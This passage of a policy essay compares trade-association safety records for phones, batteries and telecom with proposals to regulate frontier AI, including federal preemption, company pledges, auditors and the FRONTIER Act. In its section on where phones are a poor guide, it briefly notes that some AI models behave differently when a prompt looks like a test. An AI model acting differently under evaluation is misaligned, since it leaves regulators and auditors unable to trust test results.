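The threat of regulation had limited effect in these cases. It led the gas industry's committee to make several other improvements to its heater standard and UL to change its woodstove labels. But the grain elevator committee knew a federal rule was coming and still refused to adopt serious dust controls. Industry may prefer to let the government impose an expensive requirement and then contest it.

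Cheit also distinguishes testing laboratories from trade associations. UL's engineers write its standards themselves and can adopt one without every manufacturer's agreement, and a manufacturer who dislikes a standard can seldom find a rival laboratory with easier requirements. But UL has a commercial reason not to conclude that a product should be off the market. Several of its officials could name only one product it would refuse to test, an electronic bucking bronco.

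Makers of radio devices, by contrast, can easily switch laboratories, so their testers are only partly independent.

Four pairs are too few to give a success rate for either sector, and another analyst might classify some of the standards differently. Cheit chose subjects that had both a private and a federal standard, whereas most private standards have no federal counterpart.

### Who changes agencies' minds

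Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that comments from business influenced the final rules, but comments from other groups did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

This fits the capture view, but an agency may change a rule because a manufacturer pointed out a real mistake. The finding measures influence on the rule's text and is weak evidence about safety. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006), a related study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention.

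Lobbying continues after the comment period, when the White House budget office reviews many rules before they take effect. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 reviewed rules and found that lobbying was associated with changes. Changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

Business does not always dominate. In Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), policy historians often credited significant policy changes to advocacy groups, though trade associations and businesses are far more numerous. Historians may notice major new laws more than little-publicised deletions from technical rules, so both findings could be right. Maraam Dwidar's research, described in an interview published by the Niskanen Center, suggests that agencies respond most to coalitions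 that combine different kinds of organisation. This may partly explain why the FCC accepted so much of the joint proposals from carriers, call centres and disability groups.

### The cases side by side

The table covers the main tactics in telephones, televisions, batteries, radio and broadband. The last column is a judgement based on timing and on whether a comparison case existed.

| Tactic | Case | Backstop | Who tested | Outcome measured | Confidence that the tactic caused it |
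|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defending a published federal test | Telephone registration, 1970s | Federal rule | Makers or laboratories they hired | Few documented network problems | Medium |
| Softening a bill | Television X-rays, 1968 | Federal limit from 1970 | Makers and government inspectors | All 259 sets passed in one phase of testing | High for the weaker penalties; no sign that exposure rose |
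| Tightening a private standard | Television fires, 1970s | CPSC rule in preparation, later dropped | UL and makers | Almost 90% of plastic cabinets built to pass; apparent fall in fires | Medium for cabinets, low for fires |
| Running certification | Phone batteries | Carriers' refusal to sell uncertified phones | Approved laboratories, including Samsung's | Note 7 fires; no reliable count for other phones | Low |
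| Seeking faster approvals | Private radio certifiers | FCC can withdraw recognition | Laboratories that makers choose and pay | No estimate of devices over the limits | Unknown |
| Suing over a rule | Backup power, 2007 | None | Nobody | Rule never took effect | Medium for stopping the rule; unknown for lost calls |
| Pledging while a rule was pending | Storm roaming, 2016 | None until the 2022 rule | Nobody | GAO found no way to tell whether it worked | Low |
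| Pledging while bills were pending | Phone locks, 2014 | State laws from July 2015 | Any buyer could check | iPhone robberies fell 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco | Very low for the pledge, fairly high for Apple's lock |
| Negotiating with users | Hearing aids, 2015 | 1988 Act and binding FCC targets | Laboratories, before sale | Required share of models rose to 66%, 85%, then 100% | High for the rules; nobody measured hearing |
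| Negotiating with call centres | 911 location, 2014 | Height rule with small penalties | Carriers, confidentially | Calls located by newer technology rose from 17% to 80%; addresses sent for 0.9% | Low, since Apple and Google built the technology |
| Suing to displace a local rule | Berkeley's phone notice | FCC exposure limit | Laboratories that makers pay | Notice ended; nobody measured behaviour | High for ending the notice; unknown for health |
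| Suing to displace a state rule with no federal one | California net neutrality | None | Nobody | State law survived | The suit failed |

The table has much stronger evidence about rules than about injuries. It is clear, for example, that lobbying weakened the 1968 radiation Act and that the 2016 pledge replaced a disclosure rule, but neither fact shows that anyone was harmed.

Negotiating binding targets with the people affected has the best record, based on the case of hearing aids. Improving a private standard also worked fairly well when a buyer or an agency could insist on it. The worst results for the public came from an untested pledge that ended a proceeding, and from litigation that helped delay a rule until it died. Preemption suits by two associations had opposite results, so the effect of such a suit is hard to judge without knowing what federal rule remains.

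### A prediction, and cases that fit badly

The cases suggest that safety should improve more when outsiders can measure whether companies kept a commitment, when the tester is independent of those companies, when the people at risk helped negotiate the commitment, and when a rule or a serious threat of one remains in force. Safety should get worse when federal law displaces state rules without replacing them.

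The hearing-aid agreement met nearly all four conditions for improvement, and the 2016 storm framework met almost none. The 911 Roadmap was in between, because call centres took part and a height rule was available as a fallback, but the public couldn't see the test results. The prediction came from these cases, so it is unsurprising that they fit, and Responsible Care is a fairer test.

Responsible Care had no emission targets, outside tester or penalties in its first decade. It failed on pollution, as one would expect, but may have succeeded on accidents. Outside certification after 2005 should have helped, but two studies found no sign that it did. An independent tester is therefore probably not enough when the test covers paperwork instead of results.

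The last part of the prediction is the least tested. The associations lost the broadband case, so California kept its law and nobody saw what happens when a state rule disappears and no federal rule replaces it. The nearest evidence is the appliance bargain, in which states gave up their powers and federal updates came years late. But the old limits remained in force, so people had more protection than they would have had without any limits.

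Apple fits the prediction poorly for a different reason, since it added its phone lock before CTIA's pledge or any state law. Counting the pressure from prosecutors as a backstop would make the prediction almost impossible to disprove, because any public complaint would then count as a threat of regulation. It is better to accept that Apple had its own commercial reason to act.

Verizon had a similar reason. It built its reputation on reliability and put backup generators at many of its cell sites, though no federal rule required any carrier to do so. Competition can therefore produce safety without a mandate or an association, but callers on a weaker network get little benefit unless their carrier has a working roaming agreement with the stronger one. Verizon also signed the 2016 framework, which combined all carriers' outage figures. Separate figures might have helped it win customers,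 so even a company with a strong network may prefer less disclosure.

The prediction therefore applies mainly to companies that would not act alone. It matters less for the leaders, and Short and Toffel's results suggest it matters most for firms with bad records.

Telephone registration is also an awkward case because manufacturers could use their own tests, yet the FCC reported few problems. This was probably because telephone companies could trace faults themselves. Independent testing is much more valuable where nobody can trace the harm.

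The rule-making process for phone radiation was weak, but the outcome seems to have been mostly safe. From how rules are made, we can predict only how likely someone is to catch a danger, and sometimes there is no large danger to catch.

### Moving between the FCC and the associations

People often cite moves between regulator and industry as proof of regulatory capture. Three CTIA presidents have also served on the FCC, two of them as chairman.

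Tom Wheeler ran the cable industry's association before leading CTIA from 1992 to 2004, when it negotiated the first 911 location deal. He became FCC chairman in November 2013. On the simple theory, he would be expected to favour the companies he had represented.

Wheeler's record as FCC chairman is mixed. In early 2015 the FCC tightened the carriers' 911 Roadmap and imposed net neutrality rules, which CTIA sued to stop. But during his tenure it also accepted CTIA's storm framework and left radio certification entirely to private certifiers.

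Wheeler's experience may have made him more confident in opposing the industry, because he knew which of its objections to believe. It may also have made him more willing to accept a voluntary framework. Both could be true, but we can't confirm either from any vote.

Meredith Attwell Baker moved in the other direction, from the FCC to industry. She was a commissioner from 2009 to 2011 and voted in January 2011 to let Comcast buy control of NBCUniversal. That May she announced that she was leaving to lobby for the merged company. She became CTIA's president in 2014 and served until Ajit Pai replaced her. It was reasonable to object to the timing of her first move, which looked bad. But the commission approved the merger by four votes to one, so her vote did not decide it, and she joined CTIA three years after leaving the agency.

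Pai chaired the FCC from 2017 to 2021. During that time it repealed the net neutrality rules, kept the phone radiation limits and told a judge that Berkeley's notice misled people, all of which CTIA wanted. But it also set a stricter standard than CTIA had proposed for locating 911 callers vertically, and refused to relax it for the largest carriers.

Party explains much of this better than career does. Wheeler, a Democrat, supported net neutrality rules, and Pai, a Republican, opposed them, as did most commissioners from their parties. To show a career effect, researchers would need to compare the votes of commissioners who later joined industry with those of same-party colleagues who did not. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) write that research had yet to account for insider expertise in agency rulemaking, where most lobbying takes place.

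A former official may be most valuable for knowing whom to call and which arguments the staff will take seriously. That knowledge would influence the details of rules without changing many votes, and its influence would be very hard to see from outside. A ban on lobbying for some years after leaving office deals with the most obvious problem, a job offer soon after a vote. It would not have affected Wheeler's appointment, because he went from industry to government.

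### How much a small sample can show

The table has 12 cases, but four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, so at least four combinations have no example. The cases also aren't independent. CTIA appears in most of them and the FCC in nine, so a habit of one agency could look like a general pattern among associations.

Conflict also affected which cases are in the table, because a lawsuit or recall leaves a long public record, while a committee that quietly agrees on a sensible plug design leaves almost none. Suppose 90 of an association's 100 safety efforts work and 10 fail. If all 10 failures attract attention but only 5 of the successes do, a reader of the record will see 10 failures in 15 cases, or two-thirds, when the true rate is 10%.

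The bias can also favour the associations. If lobbyists persuade an agency not to propose a rule, there may be no docket or vote to record. Nobody knows which of these gaps is larger, so we can't calculate from these cases how often associations help or harm safety.

These cases are better evidence about how particular arrangements fail. One example is enough to show that a manufacturer's laboratory can pass a dangerous battery, or that a pledge can leave an agency unable to tell whether companies kept it. The closest comparisons are also stronger evidence than the rest. Comparing hearing-aid compatibility with volume control gives fairly good evidence for agreeing on a test before setting a deadline, although the volume requirement may simply have been harder to meet.

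## What carries over to frontier AI

CTA and CCIA, which both spent decades on rules for phones, broadcasting or telephone networks, now also lobby on AI. Both want one national rule instead of different state rules. AI companies have made safety pledges, formed an industry group and begun discussing a standards body. The record on phones and batteries helps predict how well these measures will work, except where AI differs too much from phones.

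### CTA's case for a moratorium

In May 2025 a House committee proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In a letter supporting it, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) told the Speaker that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending in the states and that small firms, which make up 80% of its members, could not follow 50 sets of rules. The association cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as precedents and credited them with allowing the commercial internet to flourish.

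The 1996 Act limited the states but also created federal duties. It barred states from keeping competitors out of the telephone business and towns from rejecting antennas over radio emissions that met the FCC's limits. States could still protect public safety and consumers if they treated competitors alike. The Act required established telephone companies to connect with new rivals and gave the FCC 180 days to put emission rules into force. The 2025 moratorium would have limited the states for ten years without creating any comparable federal duties for AI developers.

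Section 230, another part of the 1996 Act, is a better precedent for CTA. It shields websites from most state-law claims over what their users post, and Congress added little federal regulation to replace those claims. Many people credit it with helping American internet companies grow, but people still argue about whether it made users safer.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act blocked new taxes on internet access and taxes that singled out online commerce. It shows how long a pause can last, because Congress first passed the ban for three years, then kept renewing it and made it permanent in 2016. The act displaced no safety rules, so it can't show what happens when Congress displaces them.

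In June, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) made a more careful argument in a letter to the Senate's leaders. It said states could still act against deception, discrimination and safety risks through laws that did not single out AI. That would have preserved a lot of protection, since ordinary fraud law covers scams that use a cloned voice. But general laws mostly apply after the harm. They don't require developers to test a model before release or report a near miss, and a state that wanted either requirement would have had to write a rule for AI developers.

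### CCIA's $600 billion and Connecticut's law

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from companies adopting AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

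The estimate holds only if state laws slow adoption, adoption raises productivity, and productivity raises tax receipts. If the laws slowed adoption only a quarter as much as Wagener assumes, and the rest of the estimate scaled in proportion, the tax gain would be about $140 billion. Some gain is plausible because compliance costs money, but the figure measures only the effect on the federal budget, not whether the state laws prevent harm.

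CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Only about 12% passed, so CTA's warning about more than 1,000 bills overstated the problem. Still, 131 new laws in a year is a lot for a small company to read, even if most don't apply to it.

In Connecticut, CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a committee hearing in March 2026. In May it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, arguing that it risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. Fragmentation is a better argument to make to Congress than to a state, because a governor can't create a national rule by vetoing a bill.

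### From a moratorium to a floor

The federal proposals differ mainly in what would protect people once the state rules had gone.

| Date | Proposal | Federal protection in place of state rules | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | None specific to AI | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | None specific to AI | Justice Department task force to sue states |
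| March 2026 | White House framework | A "minimally burdensome" standard for Congress to write | No statute |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, House draft | Transparency, incident reports, outside verification | Sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July |
| July 2026 | FTC policy statement | Existing consumer protection law | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders | In committee |
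| November 2026 | Revised outline of the FRONTIER Act | Federal duties plus any stricter state law | Sponsor has not released full text |

The Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill on 1 July 2025. That December, President Trump signed the executive order, which made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money and told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The White House framework of 20 March 2026 set out seven priorities for Congress, starting with protecting children, and asked it to act in some areas and refrain in others, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*.

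Several AI frameworks were already circulating in Congress when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill in June that would have preempted state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill was also very broad, and Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, wrote that it would put existing federal programmes into law.

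In July the two sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. In their summary, the sponsors name California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws they have in mind. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI and apply their general laws.

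On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that changed the clause to floor preemption, which would let states keep laws more protective than the Act. The timing suggests that the elections mattered, since Democrats take over the House in January. On the same day, Sara Jacobs and two other House members published the outline of a rival bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

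The federal government can also block state rules without a preemption statute. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. The bill died in the state senate after a letter from the White House, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia has since won a senate seat and plans to try again.

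San Francisco gave up its phone warning rather than keep paying for a lawsuit. Colorado similarly replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 with a milder one based on notices, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The suits may not have been decisive, because Colorado had other reasons to reconsider the old law, which businesses disliked.

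Federal agencies are in a weaker position. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a policy statement that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed that law, as Sequeira noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to override state law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. EPIC's position may be too broad, because valid federal regulations can override state law, but a policy statement isn't a regulation.

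The executive order also directed the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override state laws. The FCC doesn't appear to have adopted one, and Broadband Breakfast lists only the order, the White House framework and the FTC's statement as the main attempts of the past year. An FCC standard would face the objection that defeated the agency's ban on state broadband rules, which is that an agency can override state law only where it has power to regulate. No statute gives the FCC general power over AI models.

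### Pledges and industry bodies

The historical cases suggest that a safety measure works better when outsiders can measure compliance, the tester is independent, the people at risk helped negotiate it, and a rule backs it. Most company pledges on AI meet only the last condition, and only in some states.

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, partly by outsiders. The pledge didn't specify a test or a passing score. A customer could check CTIA's phone-lock pledge by buying a phone, but nobody outside an AI company can tell whether its testing was thorough. Several companies have also published frameworks describing which dangers would lead them to add safeguards. These are easier to check, but each company can rewrite its own framework when it becomes inconvenient.

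State laws have begun to supply the missing rule, much as Minnesota and California did for phone locks. The FRONTIER Act would do so nationally by requiring large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The FCC took a similar step in 2022 when it turned the carriers' storm pledge into a rule.

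The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing to a trade association for frontier AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in 2023 to share safety research and good practice, but it doesn't certify models. The chemical industry's code may have reduced accidents at members' own plants, but it did not measurably improve the air nearby. The forum is likely to follow a similar pattern, doing best on risks that hurt its members directly, such as the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It is likely to do least where safety would delay a profitable release and most of the danger falls on other people.

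A standards body could go further. Rubio-Licht (2026), citing CNN, reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed one that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American securities industry pays for.

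FINRA can fine stockbrokers and expel them from the business, and a federal agency supervises it. Those powers matter more than who pays for it. An AI body that tested models but could not stop a release would probably resemble the chemical industry's code more than the nuclear industry's inspection body. Rubio-Licht also lists OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act as a sign that the industry is looking for ways to be held accountable. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill, and CCIA was not among them.

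### Auditors that developers hire

The FRONTIER Act would set stricter requirements for larger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks, and report serious safety incidents. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need an annual audit of whether it followed its framework. A developer with both $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" for continuing checks.

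The annual audit is the less promising of the two checks, because a company could follow a weak framework perfectly. It also resembles the chemical industry's outside certification, which checked management systems and had no detectable effect.

Verifiers would judge something closer to results, namely whether a company's safeguards reach "acceptable levels", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They could see unredacted records at any time, and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model, initially for up to 45 days. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible-AI work at Meta, argues that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits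 That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The power to suspend a model would address that concern well if the Secretary used it.

The developer would choose its verifier and presumably pay it. A radio laboratory can serve many manufacturers, but few companies would need an AI verifier, so each verifier would depend heavily on each client. If a verifier had four clients of equal size, losing one over a harsh report could cost it a quarter of its income. The bill tries to reduce this conflict of interest by licensing verifiers, banning material misrepresentations in their reports and having GAO report every year on their independence. It could do more by letting the agency assign verifiers and collect the fees.

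Utah legislators are considering the same conflict of interest. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that, at a discussion on 1 December, Fiefia said the legislators were weighing mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts when companies select and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, replied that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

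Schruers is right that a requirement without a settled test tends to go badly, as the FCC found with volume control on phones. But waiting for a complete standard could take years, because private committees work by consensus. The revision of the phone battery standard took three and a half years. A company that preferred no audits at all would also have reason to ask that audits be defined first. Some duties can start before anyone agrees on how to score a model, such as publishing a developer's framework, reporting incidents and protecting employees who raise concerns.

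### Who supplies the evidence

If the expertise view is right, companies should bring regulators knowledge that nobody else has. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this idea on 2,664 public comments in 40 federal AI proceedings. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

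Businesses cited less than every other kind of organisation. Comments of the same length from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses and government documents at more than twice the rate, but they did not cite significantly more research. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms make informal arguments while their associations supply the legal ones.

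When companies cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer-reviewed when they submitted the comment, compared with 38.5% for universities. Researchers in this field routinely circulate early drafts, and preprints made up 42% of all the research that commenters cited, so the company figure isn't damning. Associations hardly ever cited their own work, which accounted for 7 of 443 references.

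The results are evidence against one form of capture, in which companies overwhelm an agency with technical studies, but they don't rule out others. A company can describe its internal test results without citing anything, and an official may give that more weight than a dozen references, even though nobody outside the company can check it. The sample also leaves out private meetings, testimony to Congress and lobbying, where the researchers think industry has an enormous advantage. The study doesn't measure how agencies used what commenters supplied. The older research on business comments studied influence more directly and found that the comments changed final rules, but it did not cover AI.

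Getting access to the product is a bigger problem for AI safety research than for phone research. A scientist can buy a phone and measure its radiation, and the funders of the Interphone cancer study could protect the researchers' independence by passing money through a cancer charity. An AI developer often controls both the money and the model, and may know about failures that outsiders haven't seen. An independent fund for safety research would therefore help much less if the researchers had no right to examine the models. The FRONTIER Act gives that right to verifiers but, judging by its summary, not to academics.

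### Where phones are a poor guide

The largest difference is that frontier models have no agreed pass-or-fail test. A laboratory can measure a phone's absorption rate, but no score separates a model that could help someone build a biological weapon from one that couldn't. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Some models also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. These problems strengthen the lesson from 911 calls, where carriers could meet a target on paper while callers in tall buildings stayed hard to find. But the lack of an agreed test removes much of the case for certification, which worked reasonably well for hearing aids because a test already existed.

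Developers can also retrain a model after release, give it new tools or loosen its safeguards, so a test of the launch version soon goes out of date. Samsung's second battery failure was similar, since the bad welds appeared in cells made after the first checks. The FRONTIER Act would require a new report after a "substantial" modification and give an agency 180 days to define the word. A narrow definition would leave most updates unexamined.

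A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can withdraw it everywhere within minutes, while Samsung spent months recovering phones. The developer loses this safety advantage if it publishes the weights or someone steals them, because nobody can recall the copies.

Frontier AI could also cause more harm than consumer electronics, and to different people. A faulty phone mainly harms its buyers, who complain, sue and switch brands, whereas the victims of an AI-enabled cyberattack or engineered disease may never have used the model. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market pressure and liability do least to prevent this kind of accident, partly because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the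 owners' expected loss is only $200 million, so they have reason to spend too little on prevention.

Trout also points to a race for market share and to founders' overconfidence. He proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks through a specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly, so that each developer would have a financial reason to watch the others. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning about limited losses is standard economics.

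Severe harm therefore strengthens the warning against leaving safety to an industry's own code. It also weakens the method used in all these cases, which is to judge rules by the injuries that follow. New York could adjust its battery rules as it counted deaths. If frontier AI had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be an 82% chance of ten years without one (0.98^10), and a voluntary system would look successful throughout. Regulators would have to rely on near misses instead, which makes incident reporting more important for AI than it was for phones.

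Oversight is easier when there are few leading developers, because an agency can send staff to five companies far more readily than to every importer of hoverboards. Frontier rules, at least, also avoid CTA's main worry about small firms, because a start-up that uses someone else's model would not reach the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. However, according to the summary, the agency can raise those thresholds, and the summary mentions no power to lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, the rules could miss those models.

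A few firms can agree more easily than many can, which helps them set standards but also raises their antitrust risk, because the law restricts agreements among competitors. Fear of lawsuits could make companies' lawyers wary of joint safety work.

The electronics associations seldom faced antitrust problems, because their members mostly agreed on how to test products and then each decided what to sell. An agreement to hold back a new AI model would look much more like competitors limiting supply. A law avoids this problem, since companies that obey the same rule aren't conspiring. Voluntary agreements are therefore a weaker option for the most dangerous models than they were for phones, and a company that wants everyone to slow down has more reason to ask for regulation.

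### One national rule, or stricter state laws as well

The industry's best argument for federal preemption is that developers cannot sensibly train one frontier model for California and another for Texas. Catastrophic risks also cross state lines, and a federal agency could see classified intelligence, hire scarce specialists and stop a dangerous model nationwide. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks. He wants states to keep authority over issues like children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

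Schruers added that states might define AI products differently, and that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. The age-verification conflict is a better example of contradictory duties than any in the phone or broadband cases. A company can sometimes meet both duties by checking a document and then deleting it, but not if the law bars it from collecting the document. But this example comes from children's online safety, which the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause leaves to the states. The laws the clause targets mostly require companies to publish, report and submit to checks, and a company can usually satisfy several such laws by meeting the strictest.

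Critics reply that the states acted because Congress didn't. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. In return for preemption, the draft did offer real duties, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside verification. But these duties would depend on an agency writing rules on time, which the Energy Department failed to do for appliances, and Fiefia told the panel that three years is a very long time in AI.

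Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Ordinary conflict preemption would settle cases where a company couldn't obey both federal and state law. Phone locks are a good precedent, since one design could meet both states' laws. Butler's approach would give companies less certainty than a federal ceiling on state rules, since any state could still add protections.

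Floor preemption is probably the better choice while the federal system is untested. States can still act if the new agency is late or the verifiers are lenient, and they will have less reason to add their own rules if the federal ones work well. The drawback is some duplicated paperwork for companies that spend billions of dollars on development.

A federal floor still leaves courts with the hard question of whether a state rule is more protective than the federal one. If the federal rule required a detailed incident report within a week and a state required a brief one within a day, the state's report would arrive sooner but contain less, so each side could call its own rule more protective. Congress could avoid much of this dispute by specifying who decides and by letting a single report satisfy both governments where the required contents overlap.
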